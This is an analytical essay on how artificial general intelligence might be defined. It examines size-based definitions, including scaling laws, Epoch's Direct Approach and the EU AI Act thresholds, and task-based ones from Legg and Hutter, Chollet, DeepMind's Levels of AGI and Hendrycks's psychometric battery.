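Size rules out the lookup table, because nobody could build one big enough. But language models have become much more capable as companies have made them larger, and some people conclude that general intelligence is what a large enough model has. "Large" can refer to the number of parameters (the numbers inside a model that training adjusts), the amount of training data, or training compute, which is the number of arithmetical operations used in training, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). For a language model, training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens in the training text.

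Anyone with the training records can work out these quantities, and no judge has to hold a conversation. The difficulty is the word "enough". Written out, the definition has two steps:

1. A model has general intelligence if and only if it is large enough.
2. A model is large enough if and only if it is large enough to have general intelligence.

Substituting the second step into the first gives "a model has general intelligence if and only if it is large enough to have general intelligence". A reader with a list of models and their sizes could not use this to tell which ones have general intelligence. "Enough" is informative only when something else fixes the amount, as the asking price fixes how much money is enough to buy a house. Nobody has independently established how many parameters general intelligence requires.

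### When every failure is a shortage of size

Suppose a company trains a model with ten billion parameters, and it cannot learn a new card game from the printed rules. A defender of the definition says the model was not large enough. The company then trains a model with a trillion parameters, which learns card games easily but cannot run a small shop for a week. The defender says the same of this model. If a model counts as large enough only when it succeeds at such tasks, no failure can count against the definition.

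A third model that succeeded in running the shop would not help the definition either. People could call it large enough only if they had already decided that running a shop, along with whatever else the model did, amounts to general intelligence. That decision would be their definition, and the model's size would add nothing to it.

People who talk about size often mean something better than a definition of general intelligence. They may mean that a large enough model would pass a test of general capability that can be described without mentioning size. A single success would confirm this hypothesis, but no failure could strictly refute it, because there is always a larger size to try. They may also mean that capability rises with scale at a particular rate, which results from the next model could refute.

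Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues at Apple make a claim of this last kind in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025). They report that, on several popular benchmarks, the logarithm of a model's accuracy follows a simple power law in the training budget, as long as the ratio of training tokens to parameters stays fixed. This means that every tenfold increase in the budget shrinks the magnitude of that logarithm by the same factor.

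Suppose such a law says that each tenfold increase in size halves the negative logarithm of accuracy. If a model gets 25% of the questions right, the next three models, each ten times larger than the last, should get 50%, 71% and 84%. If the second of these gets 55% instead of 71%, the law is wrong, and nobody can save it by saying that the model was too small, because the law already accounts for size. Repeated shortfalls like this would also be a good reason to doubt that any affordable model will pass a test of general capability, but they would not count against the circular definition.

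### What people have claimed about size

Gubrud (1997) gave one of the earliest definitions of AGI in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, where he was concerned with future arms races. He described advanced AGI as AI that is at least roughly as complex and as fast as a human brain. It would also be able to pick up general knowledge and reason with it, and it could take the place of human intelligence in almost any industrial or military operation.

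The comparison with the brain is not circular, since neuroscientists can estimate how many connections a brain has without deciding what general intelligence is, but it adds little to the definition. An elephant's brain has about three times as many neurons as a human's, yet an elephant could not run a mine. A simple, slow machine that could run a mine, fly an aircraft and plan a battle would cause every problem that Gubrud feared. He more or less concedes this when he adds that such systems need not be conscious or resemble the brain, and that what matters is whether they can replace human brains in tasks like these. His definition is really one of general capability, and his remark about complexity and speed describes what he expected such machines to be like.

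Others have used the brain only to estimate when superintelligence might arrive. Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, compares estimates of the brain's processing power with the growth of computer hardware, and asks separately how anyone would create the software. He therefore treats matching the brain's processing power as a milestone, which a computer could reach without doing anything intelligent.

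Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors" is the most elaborate forecast of this type. It estimates how much compute it would take to train transformative AI, meaning AI with an effect on the world comparable to that of the Industrial Revolution. Cotra based the estimate on six biological quantities, including the computation a human brain performs as a person grows up and the computation performed by all the nervous systems in our evolutionary history. The combined estimate spans more than 20 orders of magnitude. The anchors are proxies, because Cotra defined transformative AI by its effects. If a model had those effects with less compute than any anchor suggests, it would be transformative and her estimate would be wrong.

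The best-known argument for size is *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), an essay the pseudonymous writer Gwern published after OpenAI released the language model GPT-3. GPT-3 was 117 times larger than its predecessor, and the gains from size had continued past the point where many researchers expected them to run out. It could also pick up tasks from a few examples in its prompt, which nobody had specifically trained it to do. Gwern calls scale "the secret of AGI". Under his strong scaling hypothesis, researchers who have found a suitable design need only train ever larger networks on ever more varied data, and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on all of that data. Under the weak hypothesis, which he attributes to the laboratory DeepMind, researchers still have to invent the parts one by one, though each part can then be scaled up.

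Gwern's argument is about what causes general intelligence, though phrases such as "the secret of AGI" can sound like a definition. A language model learns by predicting the next character or word, and Gwern describes what it must learn to predict better. A program that guesses at random needs 8 bits to encode each character. Knowing how common each letter is brings this down to about 5, and knowing which words exist brings it down to 3 or 4. At about 2 bits, the sentences start to make sense. After that, the improvements become tiny. Learning to write "she" rather than "he" after the name Janelle saves less than 0.02 bits per character, and remembering ten sentences later that a character has died saves far less. People need about 0.7 bits per character. Gwern argues that saving the last few tenths of a bit requires most of what we think of as intelligence, because a model can only do it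 by reasoning about what the text describes.

Gwern expects a network to learn to add once its training text contains too many sums to memorise, as in Levesque's example of the book of sums. However, the quantity and variety of the data force this change. More parameters alone would give the network room to memorise more sums.

In a passage on reasons to doubt the scaling hypothesis, Gwern imagines that current models might be so much too small that researchers would have to scale them up by 100 orders of magnitude. Almost no failure could refute a hypothesis that allows for this. But he also made predictions that could prove wrong. He extended the curve for prediction error by another factor of about a thousand in compute, which reduced the error from about 1.73 to 1.24 on the scale he was using. He said he didn't know what new abilities this improvement would bring, and knew of nobody who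 did. Two years later, in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, he judged that the hypothesis had held up. The essay also quotes a joke by Geoffrey Hinton, one of the pioneers of neural networks, that the answer to life, the universe and everything is 4.398 trillion parameters. That number is 2⁴², a reference to the answer "42" in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, and the joke works because any exact figure would be just as arbitrary.

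The European Union's AI Act puts duties on companies that provide "general-purpose AI models", a much broader category than AGI. Under Recital 98 of the Act, a model with at least a billion parameters, trained by self-supervision on a large amount of data, should count as displaying significant generality. In guidelines of July 2025, the European Commission switched from parameter count to training compute. It treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate text, speech, images or video.

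The two figures can give different results. By the rule of six, a model with a billion parameters reaches 10²³ FLOP only after training on about 17 trillion tokens. If it trained on one trillion, it could satisfy the recital but would fall well short of the guideline. This does little harm because both figures are proxies. The Act defines a general-purpose model by its ability to perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently, and under the guidelines a model that exceeds the compute figure but can do only a narrow task, such as transcribing speech, does not qualify. Officials can overrule the figure because they have a separate account of what it is meant to indicate, just as jewellers could replace the acid test for gold.

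### A threshold set by an ideal judge

None of these proposals derives a size from a standard of intelligence. Barnett and Besiroglu (2023) tried to do so in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, written for Epoch, an organisation that studies trends in AI. Their method, known as the Direct Approach, estimates how much compute it would take to train a model whose writing an expert could not tell from a human's over a long stretch of text. The expert's judgement sets the standard, and a formula converts that standard into FLOP.

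The formula begins with a model's loss. For each token, a language model assigns a probability to everything that might come next. Its loss on that token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that it gave to what actually came next. If it gave the right token a probability of 0.5, the loss is 0.69, and if it gave 0.01, the loss is 4.6. The unit is called a nat, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. Averaging over a large amount of human text gives the cross-entropy loss *L*. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, who had trained many models of different sizes, fitted this scaling law:

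L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

*L* is the loss, *N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants. As *N* and *D* grow, the last two terms shrink towards zero and the loss approaches *E*. Barnett and Besiroglu take *E* to be the unpredictability of human writing, which remains however good the model is, because people can continue most sentences in more than one way. On that assumption, *L* − *E* measures how far the model's probabilities are from those of human writing, a quantity called the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

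The gap also determines how quickly a judge can gather evidence. Suppose that at a certain kind of point in a sentence, people write "big" six times in ten and "large" four times in ten, while a model writes each of them half the time. A judge who knows these figures reads a text of unknown origin. Each "big" multiplies the odds that a human wrote it by 0.6/0.5 = 1.2, and each "large" multiplies them by 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. If a human did write it, the logarithm of the odds rises on average by 0.6 × ln 1.2 + 0.4 × ln 0.8, or about 0.02 nats, each time such a point comes up. This average is the gap. A judge who starts at even odds and wants to reach 99 to 1 has to add ln 99, or about 4.6, so she needs about 230 of these points. In general,

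tokens needed ≈ ln(odds) / gap per token

At a gap of 0.1 nats the judge needs about 46 tokens, and at 0.001 she needs about 4,600. (She will stop at the wrong verdict about once in a hundred texts, and allowing for this reduces the 46 to 45.)

This ideal judge knows the exact probabilities for both sources, which no person does. Barnett and Besiroglu therefore assume that a human expert reaches the same conclusions more slowly by some constant factor, which the table sets at 50. The table's last column uses the scaling law with the constants published by Hoffmann and colleagues. If the developer divides compute optimally between parameters and data, the gap shrinks in proportion to compute raised to the power −αβ/(α + β), or about −0.154.

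| Gap per token (nats) | Tokens for an ideal judge | Tokens for a judge 50 times slower | Training compute, relative to the first row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 46 | 2,300 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 460 | 23,000 | about 3 million |
| 0.001 | 4,600 | 230,000 | about 10 trillion |

By the same law, DeepMind's 2022 model Chinchilla had a gap of about 0.25 nats, so an ideal judge would have exposed it within about 19 tokens, roughly one sentence.

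The definition must also specify how long the model has to escape detection. Barnett and Besiroglu call the length a model manages its *k*-performance. In their chess example, if a grandmaster needs 250 moves on average to tell a program from another grandmaster, the program will pass in almost any single game, because nearly all games end sooner. For scientific work, the length of a scientific paper might be a reasonable choice. Epoch staff guessed at the values for transformative AI. Between the 15th and 85th percentiles, their combined estimate ranged from about 3,100 to 142,000 tokens for the required length and from about 10 to 290 for the human slowdown. The middle values are about 21,000 tokens and a slowdown of 53. At 90% confidence, these require a gap of about 0.0056 nats. With the published constants, reaching that gap takes about 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP, compared with about 10²⁵ for the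 largest training run known at the time.

Yuxi Liu (2024) explains in *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test* that minimising a model's loss amounts to maximising how long the model survives in a Turing test. He calculates that, if the scaling law holds, a GPT scaled up enough to write human-like scientific papers would cost about 200 years of the world's economic output.

### What the Direct Approach has to assume

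The Direct Approach avoids the circularity, because someone could follow an instruction to train a model with 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP without having heard of general intelligence. It also avoids a difficulty with human judges, whose competence seems to be skill at recognising intelligence. The approach instead uses an ideal judge, which needs only two lists of probabilities.

But she judges whether a text resembles human writing. Barnett and Besiroglu infer ability from this resemblance by assuming that indistinguishability implies competence, an idea they trace to Turing. For example, Sempere (2023), in *Review of Epoch's Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, says that if nobody can tell whether an expert programmer or an AI produced a whole software project, that is sufficient, though not necessary, to show that the AI can program. A capable machine might fail this test, as it might fail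 Turing's, so the 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP is meant only as an upper limit. For the same reason, the method would be unsuitable as a definition even if every number in it were right.

The assumption seems safe for a perfect imitation, but the method allows a small average gap. A model could write exactly like a scientist except at one crucial step in every 4,600 tokens, or about ten pages. At that step, a scientist chooses the correct inference 99% of the time and the model chooses it 1% of the time. Each such step adds about 4.5 nats to the gap, which averages only 0.001 nats per token. The model would be in the last row of the table and still get almost every crucial inference wrong. A judge could detect this in a long enough text, so the required length matters a great deal. But the staff's estimates of that length start at about 3,100 tokens, and a judge with a slowdown of 50 would need to see dozens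 of these failures before she was sure.

The average can also make a model seem harder to detect than it is. The loss measures how well a model predicts human text, but someone judging an imitation reads the model's text. Suppose a model writes like a person but produces a piece of gibberish once every 1,000 tokens. It still predicts human text almost perfectly, with a gap of about 0.001 nats. A judge reading a human's work needs about 4,600 tokens to be confident that a human wrote it, but a judge reading the model's work will identify it at the first piece of gibberish, after about 1,000. Barnett and Besiroglu's full formulas contain a separate term for each case, and the scaling law supplies only the term for human text.

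One can also doubt that *E* is the unpredictability of human writing. Hoffmann and colleagues obtained this constant by fitting a curve to one family of models trained on one collection of text. A different model design or collection would give a different value, even though human writers would not have changed. A law fitted to miscellaneous web pages also may not hold for scientific papers. Epoch's own researchers later tried to reproduce the DeepMind curve and found inconsistencies in the published data. Small errors in the curve become large when it is extrapolated this far. If the exponent were 0.18 instead of 0.154, reducing the gap tenfold would take about 360,000 times the compute, not 3 million.

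Barnett and Besiroglu acknowledge most of these uncertainties. They add that treating language as a process with constant statistical properties is a simplification, and that nobody had tested the method. They suggest asking volunteers to reveal a text one word at a time and stop when they are 90% sure who or what wrote it, which would show how much slower people are than an ideal judge. They also suggest applying the method to noughts and crosses, chess and Go, and comparing its estimates with the compute that programs needed to master those games. Epoch AI also offers the method as an interactive model, and describes its own inputs as illustrative and highly speculative.

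One of Barnett and Besiroglu's adjustments comes close to the circular reasoning about size. Their first estimate gave some probability to thresholds below 10²⁵ FLOP, but developers had already trained a model with about that much compute without transforming the world, so the two moved their estimate upwards. Because they had defined transformative AI by its effects, they could observe a failure and learn from it, which makes the adjustment better than just saying "not large enough yet". They also put the original and revised curves side by side. But they admit they had no principled way to decide how far to move the estimate, and a forecaster who could make the same adjustment after every new model would never have to give up the method. To avoid this, the forecaster would need to say in advance how much compute without transformation would show that the approach was wrong.

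### Whether size is the right thing to measure

A threshold in FLOP is useful only if models trained with more FLOP are generally more capable. An early comparison showed that models with more parameters aren't always more capable. DeepMind trained Chinchilla with about the same compute as an older model, Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters (70 billion against 280 billion) and over four times as much text. Chinchilla did better on most tests, yet a threshold in parameters would have placed Gopher closer to general intelligence.

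Ranking models by training compute can also put them in the wrong order. Epoch estimated in September 2025 that OpenAI had used less compute to train GPT-5 than to train GPT-4.5, which it had released earlier that year. GPT-5 was nevertheless more capable on most tests. OpenAI had put more of its effort into the later stages of training, in which a model practises solving problems, and less into the initial stage of predicting text.

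Forecasters correct for improvements in training methods. If a new method needs half the compute to reach the same result, then 10²⁵ FLOP spent with it is equivalent to 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP spent with the old one. Epoch calls the corrected figure "effective FLOP", the amount of compute that a given level of performance would have required if algorithms had not improved. This correction is sensible for a forecast, but it undermines a definition based on size, because finding a model's effective FLOP requires measuring how well the model performs and then looking up how much compute the old methods would have needed to match it. A model then counts as large enough if it performs well enough, so the definition might as well name the performance directly.

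A definition by size also ignores compute used after training. Many recent models can write out thousands of tokens of working before they answer, and they solve more hard problems when they can write more. The same model, with no change to its parameters or training, might pass a test of general capability when given an hour per question and fail when given a second, but a definition by size has to classify it the same way in both cases. This is also a practical problem, because a company can now get better answers by paying for more compute, without training a larger model.

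Scale still matters a great deal, because performance usually improves when developers keep the method fixed and increase the compute, as the results from Apple and DeepMind illustrate. When two models come from the same period and use similar methods, training compute is decent evidence of capability, much as years of schooling are evidence of what a person knows. Regulators have a good reason to use it, because they can ask for the figure before anyone has run a test.

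### What AI researchers expect from scaling

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence surveyed its community for a report on the future of AI research. In AAAI (2025), 76% of respondents rated it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that "scaling up current AI approaches" would yield AGI. News coverage linked the result to language models. Fortune (2025) set it beside a remark by Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, that nobody would reach human-level AI just by scaling up large language models. However, "current AI approaches" covers more than language models. The question was also only about scaling, so someone who expects AGI within ten years from a mixture of scale and new ideas could answer "very unlikely".

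The survey had 475 respondents. About 20% were students, 67% gave a university as their main affiliation and 19% worked in corporate research. Just over half were in North America. All the respondents chose to take part, so the sample may not represent AI researchers as a whole, and staff of the companies that train the largest models probably made up a small part of it.

The 76% may also come from far fewer than 475 people, because respondents could choose which topics to answer questions about. Slightly over 55% answered the questions on reasoning, 36% answered those for the chapter *AI Perception vs. Reality*, and 31% answered those on robots and other embodied systems. In the chapter on ethics, percentages such as 58.75 and 49.38 are what 160 respondents would produce. If about as many people answered the questions on AGI, chance could shift the 76% by about 7 points either way. People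 with strong views about AGI may also have been more likely to answer those questions. The report came out in March 2025, several months before GPT-5, so it records what researchers expected at that time.

The survey therefore deserves modest weight as a forecast, but it is better evidence of what researchers mean by "AGI". If AGI were by definition what a large enough model has, "very unlikely" would be a confused answer. Three-quarters of respondents saw nothing confused about it. They took AGI to be something a model could lack at any size, so they must have had some other idea of what it is.

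## Defining general intelligence by the range of tasks a system can do

One definition of general intelligence is the ability to succeed at many different tasks, whatever the system is like in other respects. This definition doesn't require comparing a machine's answers with a person's. A machine that instantly multiplies two nine-digit numbers gets credit for it, whereas in Turing's game it would have to hide the ability.

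A task-based definition isn't circular if people can list the tasks and recognise success without relying on the idea of general intelligence. But a list of chess problems and a list of household chores would pick out different machines, and no system can do every task anyone could invent. Someone therefore has to choose the tasks and decide how much each one counts, and the quality of the definition depends on how well those choices are justified.

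### Every environment a computer could simulate

The most ambitious choice is to include every task. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) collected definitions of intelligence from psychologists, condensed them into "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and then turned this into a formula.

In their framework, an agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward, a number between 0 and 1, and the agent replies with an action. In one of their examples, the environment tosses two coins and the agent guesses how many heads will come up, winning a dollar if it is right. With fair coins, the best policy is always to guess one. If the coins are biased, an agent that learns from the results will do better. Almost any game, exam or job can take this form, and the agent learns the goal from rewards instead of language,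 much as a dog does from treats.

The formula is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over every μ in E

- π is the agent, a rule that gives the probability of each possible next action after any history of observations, rewards and actions.
- μ is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of each possible next observation and reward.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer program could specify and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
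- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, so it lies between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it to a chosen all-purpose computer, called the reference machine.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment in the total. Each extra bit of program halves it.
- Σ adds up the weighted rewards, and the total, Υ, is the agent's "universal intelligence".

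A trillion zeros in a row have low Kolmogorov complexity because a very short program can print them, while a long random string has high complexity because no program much shorter than the string can print it.

The weights have to be unequal because E contains infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight, citing Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. They point out that intelligence tests already reward people for following it. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits the first four numbers but gives 58 as the fifth, which an examiner would mark wrong.

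Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, scores very low on Legg and Hutter's measure because it does well in one fairly complex environment and badly almost everywhere else. A crude learner that keeps a table of which actions have worked well ranks above it. Legg and Hutter don't know where a human would rank. They suggest that people might not score very highly compared with some learning algorithms, since much of the human brain specialises in processing sensory information. Their measure doesn't define general intelligence as what humans have.

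Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because no program can work out K for every environment. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, describe Υ as only asymptotically computable, which makes it hard to turn into a practical test. Legg and Hutter reply that they offered a definition, not a test, and compare it with the definition of a random sequence. If mathematicians defined a random sequence as one that passes a particular set of tests, someone could construct a sequence with a regular pattern that passed all of them. It is better to define randomness as the absence of any pattern and accept that every test of it is imperfect.

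An agent's score under the formula also doesn't depend on how it chooses its actions, so Block's lookup table can score well. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) studies a version in which later rewards count for less. In that version, a table that stores enough of the best possible agent's first moves can come arbitrarily close to the top score, whatever it does afterwards. Anyone who agrees with Block about the table must therefore reject this definition or add a storage limit to it.

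### How the reference machine changes the ranking

The formula includes every environment, which seems to remove any choice of tasks, but someone must still choose the reference machine used to measure program length. This choice matters because a program that is short on one machine may be long on another.

Suppose there are only two environments, Puzzle and Trap, and two agents, Learner and Idler. Puzzle rewards an agent for spotting a pattern. Trap gives full reward to an agent that does nothing on its first turn, and never rewards an agent that does anything else. Learner experiments from the start, while Idler never does anything.

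| Environment | Weight on machine 1 | Weight on machine 2 | Learner's reward | Idler's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzle | 2⁻² = 0.25 | 2⁻¹⁰ ≈ 0.001 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Trap | 2⁻¹⁰ ≈ 0.001 | 2⁻² = 0.25 | 0 | 1 |

On machine 1, Learner scores 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.225 and Idler scores 0.25 × 0.1 + 0.001 × 1, or about 0.026. On machine 2, Learner scores about 0.001 and Idler about 0.25. Idler, which does nothing, therefore ranks as more intelligent than Learner on machine 2, although neither agent has changed.

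A theorem shows that complexity, K, differs between two machines by at most the length of a program that makes one imitate the other. A few extra bits hardly matter when K is in the millions, but each bit changes a weight in the formula by a factor of two, so the eight-bit differences in the table change the weights by a factor of 256.

Leike and Hutter prove that changing the reference machine can give any agent, however good, a score near zero. They take an agent that is optimal on one machine and construct an environment that gives no reward after that agent's first action and full reward after any other. They then choose a second machine that gives this environment 99.9% of the weight. The agent now scores no more than 0.001, while any agent that starts differently scores at least 0.999. Conversely, for any agent that a computer could run, including one that does nothing, some reference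 machine gives it almost the highest possible score. Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure, which Hutter helped to invent, is "entirely subjective".

Leike and Hutter also show that no agent does at least as well as another in every environment and better in some. If two agents behave differently at some point, some environment leads them to that point and then rewards one forever and the other never. Making this the standard for greater intelligence would avoid the choice of machine, since the ranking would be the same on every machine, but it would never rank one agent above another. Even the most foolish agent does better than others in some possible environment, so comparing agents requires giving some environments less weight than others.

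Legg and Hutter had already acknowledged in 2007 that changing the machine could change the ranking, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the machines were simple. They may be right, since the machines in the later proofs are contrived, and Leike and Hutter call them unnatural. However, nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural machine. One attempt ranked machines by how easily other machines could imitate them, but the calculation does not converge. Another allows only machines that a short program on some standard computer can imitate, which leaves the choice of standard computer open.

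A reasonable person would reject machine 2 for ranking Idler above Learner, because she already thinks Learner is more intelligent. This makes the grounds for adopting the formula circular, though not the formula itself, as when a tester compares a machine with adults instead of newborns. The circularity is tolerable if people agree about the clear cases, but some of the formula's authority then comes from their judgement and not from mathematics.

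Using Occam's razor to weight environments is also open to doubt. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports linking intelligence to good decisions in many environments but rejects giving more weight to environments with shorter descriptions. A short description doesn't make an environment common or important. A hospital takes a very long program to describe, but an agent that could cope with one would be more valuable to most people than an agent that excelled at guessing coin tosses.

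### How quickly a system learns

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, defines a system's intelligence as how efficiently it learns new skills across some range of tasks, rather than how well it performs them. His definition takes into account what the system's makers built in, how much practice it had, and how far the new tasks differ from those it had already met.

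Suppose three programs each win 80% of their games at a new card game. Programmers wrote a winning strategy into the first, the second played ten million hands, and the third read the rules and played twenty hands. A test of skill would score them equally, but the third is far more intelligent on Chollet's definition. He argues that developers can produce skill with unlimited built-in knowledge or training data, but that neither gives a system any ability to handle something new.

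One of Chollet's examples is OpenAI Five, a program that beat top human players at the video game Dota 2 in 2019. It had trained on the equivalent of 45,000 years of play, and it could use only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. When OpenAI let the public play against it, players who were not champions found within days how to beat it reliably. Chollet also imagines an engineer who solves one type of IQ test question and writes the solution down as a program. The program is no more intelligent than a sheet of paper with a proof written on it, because only finding the solution required intelligence.

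Chollet's definition disqualifies Block's lookup table because its programmers supplied every answer. Block says something very close about the table, but Chollet's definition doesn't require a theory of what thinking is. However, nobody can apply the definition by watching behaviour alone. Two programs could behave identically in every test and differ in intelligence because of how they were made. An examiner would need the training records and some way of measuring built-in knowledge, and it is hard to say how much practice a language model has had at a task when its training text covers much of the internet.

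Someone must still choose the range of tasks. Chollet appeals to the No Free Lunch theorem, under which all problem-solving methods do equally well on average across every possible problem. If every continuation of 2, 4, 6, 8 were equally likely, 10 would be no better a guess than 58. No system, human or artificial, can be good at learning in general, so generality has to mean generality across a limited set of tasks.

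Chollet accepts that the set of tasks is a human one, and compares intelligence with physical fitness. Human bodies evolved for life on the savanna but can climb Everest, swim across lakes and play basketball. They are general only in a limited sense, since they could not function on the surface of Venus. He argues that human minds are general in the same limited sense, and that AI researchers should therefore use human tasks as their reference. He tries to put this into practice with ARC, a test made of puzzles that should be new to whoever takes it. The test has since reached a third version, ARC-AGI-3.

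Chollet's definition also leaves out part of what people mean by intelligence. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about his proposal, accepts that efficient learning is a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that the ordinary idea reduces entirely to it. Legg and Hutter had asked whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult. The child may learn faster and yet make mistakes that any adult would avoid. A machine that had mastered every existing profession, however inefficiently, would transform the economy even if it were slow to learn a new one. It would be an AGI on OpenAI's economic definition, but it might not be very intelligent on Chollet's. The definitions disagree because OpenAI's concerns what a machine can do now, while Chollet's concerns what it could learn to do next. General capability, which includes success at unfamiliar tasks, requires some existing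 skill and some ability to learn.

### Skilled adults as the yardstick

Most proposals since then have openly used people to set the standard. One example is *Levels of AGI* (2023), by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, including Legg. It separates performance (how well a system does a task) from generality (how many kinds of task it can do). An "Emerging" system is at least as good as an unskilled person. "Competent", "Expert" and "Virtuoso" systems reach at least the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles of skilled adults, and a "Superhuman" one outperforms everyone. Skilled adults are those who have the skill relevant to the task, so a system's written English is compared with that of people who are fluent in English.

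A system can be at any of these levels in a narrow field or across a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. Morris and colleagues classed chess programs such as Deep Blue as narrow Virtuosos and ChatGPT as an Emerging AGI. They thought no system had yet reached Competent AGI, the level closest to what many people mean by "AGI".

Human performance is used here only to measure how well a machine does each task. A machine can reach the 90th percentile by methods no human would use, and it loses no credit for being recognisably a machine. Morris and colleagues did not supply the list of tasks, but they said that it should contain tasks people value and that researchers should keep adding to it. It is also unclear how "a wide range" applies to uneven results. If a system is at the 95th percentile on 60 tasks out of 100 and worse than an unskilled person on the other 40,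 it is an Expert AGI if most tasks are enough and not even an Emerging one if all are required. The levels are useful for stating a claim precisely, but two people could agree about every result and still put the system at different levels.

### A battery built on human psychology

*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. It bases its list of abilities on the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists built from decades of data on how people's scores on different mental tests correlate. The theory has one general factor at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory below it, and more than 80 narrow abilities at the bottom, according to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026). *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*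 (2025) reports that nearly all major IQ tests now follow this theory.

Hendrycks and colleagues test ten components: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, visual processing, auditory processing and speed. They adapt tests that psychologists use on people and score each component out of ten. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27 out of 100 overall, and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57. GPT-5 did well on knowledge, reading and mathematics but scored zero for storing long-term memories, because it could not retain what it learned from one conversation to the next.

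The jump from 27 to 57 is large, but its significance depends heavily on how the scores are combined. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that a system scoring 90% on speed and zero on storing memories would still earn nine points for its speed, and he doubts that anything with no lasting memory is generally intelligent. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* varies the kind of average. If a system scores 90 on nine components and 10 on the tenth, the ordinary average is 82. The geometric mean, which multiplies the scores together and takes the tenth root, is 72. The harmonic mean, which gives weak scores still more influence, is 50. The argument for the stricter averages is that, in people, a severe weakness in one ability usually impairs overall performance.

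The score also depends on the choice of components. One widely used version of the theory lists 16 broad abilities, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* notes that Hendrycks and colleagues left out six physical or sensory ones, including smell, touch and bodily coordination. The 16-ability version treats storing and retrieving long-term memories as a single ability. If the battery did the same and gave the resulting nine components equal weight, a model that could not store memories would lose about 5.6 points instead of 10.

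As *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) fairly points out, someone who wants to claim AGI cannot rewrite the theory of human abilities to suit their own system, so a list of abilities taken from that theory has an independent basis that Morris and colleagues' levels lack. But whoever runs the tests still decides how to adapt them to machines, weight the components and combine the results, and these decisions can determine whether a system passes.

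A deeper objection is that the categories are human ones. Chollet warned in 2019 against using psychologists' lists of abilities as a strict template for machines. He would also leave out reading, writing and other abilities that people acquire through experience, because a developer can produce them with enough data. The categories come from correlations in people's test results, and the same test may measure something different in a machine. People work out the meanings of most words from context, so someone with a large vocabulary has usually done a lot of reasoning. A language model may know the same words because it has read each of them a huge number of times. Chollet quotes the computer scientist Allen Newell, who made a similar assumption about chess in 1973, taking it for granted that the game involves planning, learning and several kinds of reasoning. It does in humans, but Deep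 Blue won mainly by searching through enormous numbers of moves.

Hendrycks and colleagues can reply that they set out to compare machines with an educated adult, so they need human categories. This is a good defence of the battery as a measure of how many human abilities a machine covers, but a weaker defence of the word "general". A machine engineered differently might solve every practical problem we gave it without having anything that corresponds to working memory.

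The battery also recalls Boring's remark that intelligence is what the tests test. Legg and Hutter think the remark is less facetious than it sounds, because an ability that affects performance everywhere may be easiest to describe through the abstract problems that reveal it. But their point about randomness is a reason not to take the remark literally. If scoring 100 on this battery were general intelligence, a company could build an AGI by training a model on thousands of similar questions until it scored 100, even if the model failed at everything else.

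### Is generality always relative to a choice of tasks?

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, argues that no amount of care over the list will produce an absolute definition. He replaces "A is an AGI" with

AGI(A | T, μ, Π, B)

A is the agent and T is a set of tasks. Here μ is a probability distribution over those tasks, which says how often each one comes up, and not a single environment as in Legg and Hutter's formula. Π scores the agent's performance, and B is its budget of computing power, memory, time and practice. To count as an AGI relative to all of these, the agent must satisfy nine conditions. Five concern general ability: breadth, adapting within a task, gaining from earlier tasks, combining skills, and coping with small changes. The other four cover pursuing goals, using tools, judging its own chances of success, and obeying constraints. Breadth, for example, requires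 that

P(Π ≥ θ) ≥ 1 − δ

On a task drawn at random from μ, the agent must reach the pass mark θ with probability at least 1 − δ. If δ is 0.05, it may fail up to 5% of the time.

Majumdar's first theorem is that an agent can be an AGI under one distribution of tasks and not under another. To prove it, he takes a task the agent does well and a task it does badly. The first distribution always produces the task it does well, the second always produces the other, and he sets the pass marks between the two scores. But a distribution with a single task lacks the breadth he introduced to rule out systems that are competent in only one domain. He also doesn't show that the agent meets the other conditions under the first distribution. One of them is that practice on earlier tasks must raise the agent's performance by a set amount, which the choice of pass marks cannot guarantee.

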